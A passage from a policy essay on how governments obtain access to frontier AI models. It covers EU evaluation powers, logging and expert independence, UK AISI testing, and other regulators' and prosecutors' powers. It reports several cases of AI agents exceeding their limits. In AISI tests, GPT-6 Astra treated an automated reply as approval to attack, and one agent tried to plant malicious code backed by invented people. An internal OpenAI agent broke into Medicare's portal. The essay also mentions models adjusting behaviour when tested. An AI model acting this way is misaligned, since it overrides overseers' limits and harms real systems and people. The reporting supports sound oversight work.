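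This is good evidence that ordinary API access can be inadequate, but not that METR needed the weights. Uuk says METR lacked the model's internal reasoning, the text a model produces while it works towards an answer. A developer can supply that text over the same connection as the answers. His other source, the review by Charnock and colleagues, shows that outside evaluators seldom see inside a model, but it doesn't show what they would find there.

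If a model can recognise a test and adjust both its answers and its written reasoning, evaluators have a stronger reason to examine its activations and perhaps retrain it. That requires white-box access, which a developer can provide while keeping the weights on its own servers. Uuk's argument therefore supports most of what Article 2 allows but gives little support to demanding a copy of the weights.

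### Should the developer be able to watch?

Article 2 lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this because a developer that watches the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. He gives no example of a developer doing so during an official evaluation, but a developer could use the log to see which questions the evaluators ask, then add a filter for those questions or train the model to answer them well. The model would then pass when the evaluators repeated the test, although its behaviour on similar questions might not have changed. The developer could also use the logged questions to prepare its next model.

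CCIA Europe replied that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55(1)(d) of the Act itself requires for systemic-risk models. It added that switching off logs could break rules enforced by data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies and financial regulators. It proposed keeping the logs and protecting the Commission's work through confidentiality commitments and controlled test environments.

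The conflict with Article 55 is less direct than CCIA Europe suggests. The article requires an adequate level of protection and does not mention logging, so a developer might compensate with other controls. Without logging, however, the developer could not see what a criminal did with an evaluator's stolen password, and a dishonest evaluator with access to the weights could copy them without leaving a trace in the developer's records.

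The Actuarial Association of Europe warned that the Commission itself may need an audit trail to prove what it did. Inspectors usually keep one as a safeguard. If the Commission fines a developer because its model failed a test, the developer may dispute the Commission's account of the test. The association wanted a narrower clause that would keep the evaluation confidential but preserve an audit trail. The Commission could keep its own record, but Articles 2 to 4 do not require it to.

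Both sides treat logging as a single thing, and much of their disagreement disappears if it is divided up. The worry about adaptation concerns the content of the tests, meaning the evaluators' inputs and the model's outputs. The worry about theft mostly concerns who connected and how much data left the building. A million answers of 1,000 words each, at about six bytes a word, amount to:

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 6 bytes = 6,000,000,000 bytes, or 6 gigabytes.

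The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, more than 300 times as much. A simple counter of outgoing data would distinguish the two without recording any questions. The counter would work less well for white-box tests, because recordings of a model's activations can also be enormous.

The regulation allows this compromise but doesn't require it. The Commission may switch off logs only to the extent necessary, so a plain data counter should be able to stay on in most evaluations. But the clause covers "any logging measures", and the Commission is the first to judge what is necessary. The regulation leaves out the draft's words "and remove", which helps developers a little because they can keep their logging software installed and turn it back on when the evaluation ends.

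### Who the outside experts are

The European Commission can evaluate a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 4 of its regulation allows it to recruit experts through a public call and keep a standing list, use a procedure under the EU's financial rules, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair.

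CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments, arguing that the panel's job is to warn of systemic risks and that the Act does not give it the task of evaluating models. But Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. The association's worry about impartiality is more persuasive, because nothing in the regulation stops a panel member from voting to send an alert about a model and then accepting an appointment to test whether the alert was right.

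When the Commission assesses an expert's independence under Article 3, it must consider:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- contracts with the developer or any other AI provider over at least the past 12 months
- previous appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission

None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, since the Commission only has to take them into account. Uuk considered the draft's version weaker than the rules of other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency, for example, bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the preceding three years. He also wanted the Commission to consider research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards. But he recognised that few people can do this work, and proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028.

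His proposed 12-month ban on experts joining a general-purpose AI company after an evaluation has more bearing on the secrecy of weights. He wanted it mainly to stop experts from giving lenient assessments in the hope of a job. The final text contains no such ban, so an expert could examine one developer's model and start work for its competitor the next month. A duty of professional secrecy would still apply, but the regulation does not require the expert to report the move, whereas outside lawyers and specialists who read a case file must report such moves for three years.

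### Ties to governments

The independence test in Article 3 is whether an expert is independent of "any provider" of an AI system or general-purpose model. An expert who advises a defence ministry, or who is paid by a government that wants to build up a national AI company, passes this test if they have no link to a provider.

A state tie can still count when it involves a company. An expert's institute and a developer arguably have shared ownership if the same government owns both, and they arguably share resources if they use the same public supercomputer. But the test would not cover informal political direction or research grants from a ministry that owns no developer.

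Experts must also make a declaration of interest under Article 10 of Regulation 2025/454, which governs the scientific panel. Uuk describes the declaration as covering conflicts of interest, including those of close family members, and does not mention governments. If the duty is broad enough, an expert might have to disclose a tie to a state. The Commission would then know about the tie, but Article 3 gives no guidance on how much it should matter.

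The AI Office takes a similar approach to the external evaluators that developers hire to meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes independence as freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. These rules are meant to stop developers from influencing their examiners, not to keep a government from learning a developer's secrets through an expert.

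Articles 3 and 4 do not require experts to have a particular nationality or a security clearance either. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person has or can use suitable information security protocols. US export rules may still restrict access to American models by nationality.

A developer that distrusts an expert can now object, which CCIA Europe had requested because companies may know of ties to competitors that the Commission has missed. The procedure is weak. The developer can comment on experts the Commission has already appointed, and the evaluation does not have to stop in the meantime. The Commission may end the appointment if the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria, but it does not have to. (The clause on termination refers to the wrong paragraph of Article 3, apparently by mistake.)

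An objection about an expert's state ties would also be difficult because independence from governments is not among the criteria. A developer could try to argue from Article 68 of the Act, which requires experts to be able to work objectively. But it would be very hard to prove "unequivocally" that an expert fails this requirement if the only evidence were a research grant and a suspicion.

### Evaluations by December 2026

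No Article 92 access decision was publicly known by early December 2026. The Commission may still have made one, because the regulation does not require it to announce a decision or publish the results. Uuk had asked for published summaries with trade secrets removed, but the final text does not provide for them.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem the most likely first subjects. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the Commission had received their replies to its questions on 24 November and expected to open a formal investigation by the end of the year or in January 2027. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed only that officials were examining the replies. Mondaq describes an evaluation under Article 92 as a possible next step when such replies are insufficient. The regulation allows the Commission to use its powers before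 opening a formal investigation.

The Commission credited ENISA's access to Mythos 5 to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to Business Standard. ENISA is also separate from the AI Office, so its tests of the model are not an example of the power in use.

The Commission is preparing to test models itself. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work. *EU-Kommission* (2026), in which etailment relays a report by the German technology site Heise, says that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission declined to give details or say which versions of the models it would test.

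A "test environment" could be a set of protected computers that connect to a developer's API, or a cluster large enough to run a frontier model. If the computers only connect to an API, the weights stay with the developer and the dispute over logs remains. A cluster would remove that dispute, because the developer would have no logs of what happens on the Commission's machines, but the Commission would need a copy of the weights. It would then have to justify the copy as appropriate and protect it from other governments' spies.

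The AI Office is also exploring deep access that would leave the material with the developer. On 27 November it invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, they would have "employee-like access" to internal models, systems, staff and documents. Participants may discuss rotating the evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. The regulation does not include these safeguards for the Commission's own experts. The invitation does not present embedded evaluation as a use of Article 92, so for now it would probably depend on the developer's consent.

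## Access that developers give to foreign testing institutes by agreement

Britain has no counterpart to Article 92, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) can test unreleased models only with the developer's consent. The British government set up the institute in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. AISI was testing unreleased American models in 2024, well before the EU's power took effect. Within about two years of its founding, it had examined more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

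Developers can give that consent through a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of two parties' intentions that courts do not normally enforce. In December 2025, AISI announced one with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It also has voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The developer then gives the institute access to a version of the model for a test period, ideally before launch, when the company can still change its safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development and in configurations never released to the public, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. According to Anthropic, the researchers also saw internal security information and data from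 its classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They looked for ways around these protections, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

Sharing results with the developer before publication matters because a finding may amount to instructions for an attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which has a similar agreement with OpenAI. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. At first it thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI did this work in July 2025, and OpenAI described it publicly in September.

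The parties also have to agree on what stays confidential. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, but planned to show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. This arrangement gives outsiders some check on what a company withholds, although the company still chooses the reviewers.

### What the British institute had access to

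AISI's publications describe its results in more detail than its access. The table shows what is public about five models it tested in 2026.

| Model | Safeguards during the test | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated | Completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated in AISI's summary | Second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations |
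| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's cyber safeguards off | 17 unauthorised actions on the open internet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's cyber classifiers off | 2 unauthorised actions on the open internet |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's cyber classifiers off | Carried out a forbidden attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the simulation's 32 steps, and reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 of them on average. A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic was therefore giving AISI successive versions of a model it had not released to the public.

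AISI probably also tested Mythos Preview with some safeguards off, though this is unconfirmed. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do.

AISI could evidently read at least some of GPT-6 Astra's internal reasoning. In AISI's September test, the model frequently requested permission before an attack, and an automatic response left the decision to the model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI could hardly have known about this reasoning from the model's actions alone.

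Nothing in the published results indicates that AISI held or inspected any of these models' weights. Tests like these require only API access with the safeguards turned off.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test that shows what access to models with their safeguards off can produce. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had intrusion-monitoring software and separate systems for managing accounts in the corporate, management and research divisions. AISI had not planted a route through it for the models to find, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

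Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but the model had no login for the network. Its goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research division's administrator password, which would give it control of the division's Windows machines. AISI gave it no further guidance.

GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

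These results overstate how easily the models could break into a well-run company. No human or AI defenders responded to alarms, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, AISI noted that the models could perform better with a larger budget or human guidance.

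A tester with a normal customer account would probably have learned much less, because OpenAI designs its standard safeguards to block this kind of activity. Britain's NCSC used the test to advise organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and warned that the newest models required a different view of the danger.

### The European Commission's talks with OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission had no such arrangement in May 2026. That month OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer but could not yet say who would use the model. He named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as candidates, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had also met with Anthropic about Mythos, and Regnier said there had been "good exchanges",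 but it had not yet gained access.

Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, and a parliamentary committee invited the company to a hearing, which it declined because of the short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if necessary, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

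Anthropic made its offer after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use Mythos to find and repair security flaws. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. The American restrictions in June further delayed the talks.

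Both sets of talks ended with access for ENISA. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that the agency received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that it received Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only.

TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos with its wait of about a week for Astra. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already begun releasing Astra to customers, whereas Anthropic had never made Mythos generally available, and the American restrictions caused part of the delay.

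ENISA's access also seems more limited than AISI's. AISI tested Astra before its release, while ENISA got it afterwards, when OpenAI had settled the safeguards for launch. A licence for defensive use suits an agency that wants to repair its own systems, but it may not allow the simulated attacks that AISI runs. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received.

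### Other governments, and Britain's own setback

Governments without their own agreement with a developer can work with AISI. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI's 2026 agreement with Australia covers good practice in testing and the exchange of research findings, but AISI's summary does not mention access to models. NATO is among the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing.

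Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he is interested in providing Mythos to governments allied with the United States, and has warned against its use for undemocratic purposes or against citizens, according to Mediafax. China is not a US ally, so a Chinese request would presumably fail. Britain and the United States can test many Chinese models without permission, because the developers publish the weights. AISI has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way.

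Even AISI has lost some access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although comparable American organisations got access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI can still use the publicly available Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the same model with stricter safeguards. But it missed testing before launch and access to the more permissive version, neither of which an ordinary customer can buy.

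Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly recounts that a senior American official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This could be consistent with AISI's test of Astra before its release, if US authorities tested the model first. A delay of a few days would be a nuisance for AISI, but if it lasted until after launch, the institute would lose its chance to influence the safeguards.

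In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, naming only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that OpenAI, at least, was still providing models with the safeguards off. But Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

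### Why developers favour some states

Britain got access to Mythos months before the EU partly because of its competence in testing models. Alliance with the United States also helps, but most EU members are American allies too, so it does not explain the difference. OpenAI says it wants to work with allied governments that have deep expertise in machine learning, national security and measurement. Britain's AISI had tested models for years before Mythos appeared, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

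A developer also needs to trust the institute's security. Government vetting of staff with security clearances gives the company some assurance about who will see its secrets. It is unclear how much clearances mattered in the Mythos talks, where the reported dispute was about secure arrangements for using the model and how much Anthropic could see of European systems.

Legal power seems to matter less than one might expect. AISI has the least legal power of the bodies discussed here but got the deepest known access. OpenAI approached the Commission almost three months before the Commission could demand anything. Anthropic more plausibly responded to pressure, but the Commission has not said whether the pressure led to the agreement.

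The home state's approval can override all of this. Britain's alliance, expertise and record of cooperation were the same in September as in April, when AISI tested Mythos Preview. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argues that the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thinks no British AI strategy should rely on AISI beyond the next two years. That looks too pessimistic given the access AISI has had since, but he is right that the developer may not be the one who decides.

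### Can a company choose its own examiner?

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said in response to the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute which relies on volunteers "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Under a voluntary system, a company can withhold the model that worries it most, or favour an institute with less strict tests. An institute that knows this may soften its findings to keep its access.

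In August 2026, AISI disclosed that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs of its cyber tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human rejected the code. AISI was partly to blame, since it had given the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets under those conditions.

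A few weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States. The company has not given a reason, but the US government's wishes seem the most likely one. The evidence mostly suggests that Anthropic was not punishing AISI for an embarrassing report. ENISA had published nothing similar and was also denied the model. OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra before release, even though it had confirmed that the institute's tests also caught GPT-5.6 Sol taking two unsanctioned actions. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident, but that does not explain why American testers got Mythos 5.1.

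If so, a British law requiring tests would not have solved the problem. Anthropic could have faced a British order to provide the model and American pressure to withhold it. Britain also could not have threatened to ban a model that was not offered there. Mandatory testing works better when a company's own reluctance is the only obstacle.

Developers may also cooperate less fully when compelled. A company under orders has reason to provide only what the order lists, and an authority can list only what it knows about. Anthropic's volunteered material included early safeguards and classifier data from models still in development, and whether Article 92 covers unreleased models is disputed. Nobody can yet properly compare compulsory and voluntary access, because no Article 92 evaluation is publicly known. A government could also combine the two by setting a legal minimum and seeking deeper access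 through voluntary agreements, but a developer might then treat the minimum as all it needs to give.

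## Requests from other regulators, prosecutors and parliaments

Many authorities can demand information from an AI developer under powers meant for other purposes, such as protecting privacy, policing online services or investigating crime. These powers can apply because developers store people's conversations, run websites and are sometimes suspected of crimes. South Korea and China also have inspection powers written specifically for AI.

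| Power | What it reaches | Penalty | Company with no local presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Any information the authority needs, personal data, premises and equipment | Up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Covered if it serves people in the EU, but fines are hard to collect |
| UK: section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023 | Documents, and live remote viewing of how an algorithm works | Up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Covered if the service has many British users or targets them |
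| Australia: reporting notices under the Online Safety Act 2021 | Written answers about safety measures | Up to A$825,000 a day, at 2025 rates | Covered if Australians can use the service |
| UK: technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | The means to hand over users' communications and data | Court injunction | The government can serve a notice abroad but can enforce only some kinds there |
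| South Korea: Article 40 of the AI Basic Act | Documents and entry to offices | Up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) for ignoring a resulting order | Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative |
| China: Articles 17 and 19 of the 2023 generative AI measures | Training data sources, labelling rules, how the algorithm works | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines under other laws | Authorities can have the service blocked |

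### Data protection authorities

The GDPR protects information about identifiable people, and each EU member state has an authority that enforces it. An authority that suspects that a model repeats private details from its training data could use Article 58 to demand the datasets, the filtering rules and the developer's test results.

It might also ask for the weights, on the ground that they are themselves personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, considered that argument in its opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

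- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident

The board's test depends on whether people can get personal data out of the model, however the model stores it. The authority has to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in July 2024, when it argued that large language models store no personal data because their weights record only statistical relationships between fragments of words.

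This dispute has only a limited effect on access to the weights, because Article 58 covers both "all personal data" and all information necessary for the authority's tasks. Those tasks could include checking a developer's claim that its model is anonymous, and some methods of extracting training data work better with the weights. An authority could therefore ask for the weights even if they later turned out to contain no personal data. It would more likely start with documents, because under the opinion, authorities should review the developer's records and may find a breach if those records do not support the claim.

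The classification matters more for what an authority can order afterwards. According to the opinion, if a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data, an authority may in some cases order the developer to erase the dataset or the model itself.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek, which had no office in Italy, what personal data it collected and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after announcing its questions, the authority still did not have the information and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

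Companies can respond to fines in the same way. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview said that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

### Online-safety notices and secret orders

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can demand any information it needs to enforce the Online Safety Act. It can also require a company to demonstrate or test an algorithm while Ofcom watches remotely, which would show Ofcom how the system behaves without giving it a copy. A company that ignores a demand commits an offence, and knowingly giving false answers can lead to prison.

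The Act's scope limits its use against AI developers. As Parliament passed it in 2023, it mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users see each other's content. X, the social network that carries the chatbot Grok, is in the last group, and Ofcom opened an investigation into it in January 2026. A chatbot that only talks to one user at a time may fall outside the Act.

Ofcom has had trouble getting small American sites to comply. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering information requests. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in a US court, refused to pay. A company with British staff and customers would find it much harder to defy Ofcom.

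Australia's eSafety Commissioner can require a service to report on how it meets the government's basic safety expectations. In October 2025 the commissioner sent notices to four companies that offer AI companions, including Character.AI, asking how they protected children from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Through these notices the commissioner gets explanations of safeguards but not access to the model. X had earlier been fined A$610,500 for incomplete answers to such a notice. It argued that the notice had gone to Twitter, which no longer existed after a merger, but lost in court twice.

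A British technical capability notice is more intrusive, and the recipient must keep it secret. It requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to comply with warrants, which can include removing encryption that the operator has applied. A minister issues the notice and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had given Apple such a notice, demanding access to encrypted backups worldwide. Apple could not publicly confirm this. It stopped offering the encryption feature to British users instead of weakening it, and brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep the existence of the case secret.

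American officials also objected, and in August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that a new notice covered only British users' data.

The Act defines a telecommunications operator so broadly that a chatbot company might qualify. Users' conversations would be the most obvious target. A warrant for interfering with equipment can also cover other information, perhaps including weights, but the government cannot get an injunction to enforce a notice supporting such a warrant against a company abroad. A developer that keeps weights in Britain would face a greater risk. The public might learn of such an order only through a leak, as happened with Apple.

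### Inspection under Korean and Chinese AI laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. If the science ministry suspects a breach of the duties on transparency, safety or high-impact uses of AI, it can demand documents or send officials into a company's offices to inspect its records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. The Act as passed sets no separate fine for refusing an inspection, and the ministry promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

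The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative if it meets a size threshold, such as a million daily users in the country. Public criticism or the loss of Korean customers would harm a frontier developer more than the maximum fine.

In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. During inspections, they must explain the source, scale and type of their training data and provide technical assistance. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China had tested models at companies' offices.

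These duties give China little material from American frontier developers that do not offer their models to the public there, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. If OpenAI or Anthropic entered the Chinese market, it would have to weigh that access against a filing that could expose part of its training methods.

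### How one state asks another for evidence

When prosecutors need evidence from a company abroad, they can ask its home state to collect it. This is mutual legal assistance, and countries usually arrange it by treaty. A French request for records in California would go through these steps:

1. The French prosecutor or judge describes the suspected offence, the evidence needed and its relevance.
2. The French justice ministry sends the request to the US Justice Department, which checks it against the treaty and American law.
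3. An American prosecutor asks a US court for an order or a search warrant.
4. The company produces the material to American officials, who send it to France.

The American order is enforceable even if the company has no office in France. However, the Justice Department can refuse the request before it reaches a court. Treaties commonly allow refusal for political offences, or if the request would harm the requested state's sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Many also allow refusal, at least for searches, unless the conduct is a crime in both countries. The United States would have an obvious security argument for refusing a request for frontier model weights.

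A request can also fail because it asks for too much or does not connect the evidence to the offence. A US presidential review group found in 2013 that successful requests took about ten months on average. States often restrict use of the evidence to the case described in the request, which gives the developer some protection if the requesting state has its own AI company.

Regulators and parliaments can seldom use this route because it is meant for criminal cases. Prosecutors can sometimes bypass it. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let authorities in one member state order users' data directly from a foreign service's representative in another member state. The rules cover what users write and store, and information about the users themselves, so they would not help a prosecutor obtain a developer's own weights.

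### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

Paris prosecutors began investigating X on 12 January 2025 after two complaints about biased algorithms, one from a member of the French parliament, according to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026). The suspected offences are normally associated with hacking: falsifying the operation of an automated data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as an organised group. In effect, the prosecutors suspected that someone had manipulated the system that chooses which posts people see.

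In July 2025, X said that French authorities had requested its recommendation algorithm and real-time data about all posts on the platform for experts to analyse. It identified two of the experts as David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi. Chavalarias, a French researcher, had led a campaign to help people leave X, and the company said Panahi had worked with him on research hostile to X. Panahi denied any involvement in the investigation and said his name had come up by mistake.

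X had good reason to doubt the impartiality of Chavalarias, an examiner who had publicly urged people to abandon its service, even if he is a competent analyst. That would justify asking for different experts or for an inspection on X's own machines, but X refused the whole demand, saying it served a political agenda and threatened free speech. The French fine for failing to answer a prosecutor's request is €3,750, or €18,750 for a company, which is negligible for X.

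The prosecutors then turned to Grok, built by X's sister company xAI. In November 2025, after Grok produced posts denying the Holocaust, they added denial of crimes against humanity and complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children to their investigation. In January 2026 they added sexual deepfakes, which are fake images of real people made without their consent. They also complained that X had not provided basic subscriber information in several cases of hate speech and antisemitism. American law generally allows companies to give foreign police this kind of data voluntarily, so X could probably have provided it without a treaty request.

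On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices together with Europol, the EU's police agency. According to the Greek site Dnews, the prosecutor's office said it ultimately wanted X to comply with French law insofar as it operated in France. A search lets officials take material that a company has refused to hand over, if it is on the premises. What the investigators took does not appear to be public, and nothing suggests that Grok's weights were kept at X's Paris offices.

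French prosecutors already had some evidence from sources other than X. They noted that X's reports about France to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that collects reports of child abuse images, fell by 81.4 per cent between June and October 2025. X had replaced its detection tool that year. The centre normally forwards such reports to police in the country concerned, which may be how the French counted them without X's help.

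The prosecutors summoned Elon Musk, who controls X, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came. In early May the prosecutors asked investigating judges to take over the case and place both under formal investigation, along with X Corp, xAI and their holding company. Being placed under formal investigation makes someone a suspect and is not a finding of guilt. If those summoned for this purpose do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*. The case can therefore continue without Musk, who called it politically motivated, but a French warrant does not by itself let anyone arrest him or collect evidence in the United States.

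There is no public record of US authorities supplying evidence. In March the Paris prosecutors alerted the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises financial markets. WTOP News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that they suggested someone might have deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI. The prosecutors were inviting US authorities to look into possible offences under American law, not asking them to collect evidence for France.

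The prospects for such a request depend on the charge. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in both countries. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, but the US Constitution protects it as speech, so an American official could refuse to help with that charge. The original request for the recommendation algorithm falls between the two, because the French see the case as tampering with a computer system, while X sees it as a matter of editorial freedom.

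### When the United States is the foreign authority

American officials face similar obstacles with Chinese developers. In February 2025 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, opened an investigation into DeepSeek and notified the company that it was violating the state's privacy law. He also sent Google and Apple civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information before any lawsuit. He wanted their analyses of DeepSeek's app and any documents DeepSeek had submitted to get it into their app stores.

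Paxton could enforce those demands because both companies do business in Texas. App stores may hold security declarations and descriptions of how an app uses data, but they would not normally have a model's weights, training records or internal test results. He would have needed cooperation from DeepSeek or assistance from China to get those. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main models, so its unpublished records were more valuable to an investigator than the weights.

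American courts can order foreign companies with ties to the United States to produce records held abroad, and can fine them if they refuse. In 2019 a federal judge fined three Chinese banks $50,000 a day each for withholding records held in China, and an appeals court upheld her contempt rulings. The banks argued that prosecutors should have used the mutual legal assistance agreement with China, but the courts accepted that this was unlikely to work. Two of the banks had American branches. The third had only an account at an American bank, which was enough under a US law specific to banking. A court could apply the same reasoning to a French developer with an office in California, although it would first have to establish its authority over the company and consider the conflict with French law. Orders to cloud companies under the US CLOUD Act are a separate way to obtain data.

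### Australia and the Medicare files

In Australia, a developer's accident led to requests from security agencies and from Parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the events from official emails and text messages. (Accounts that date the breach to 18 June presumably use American time.)

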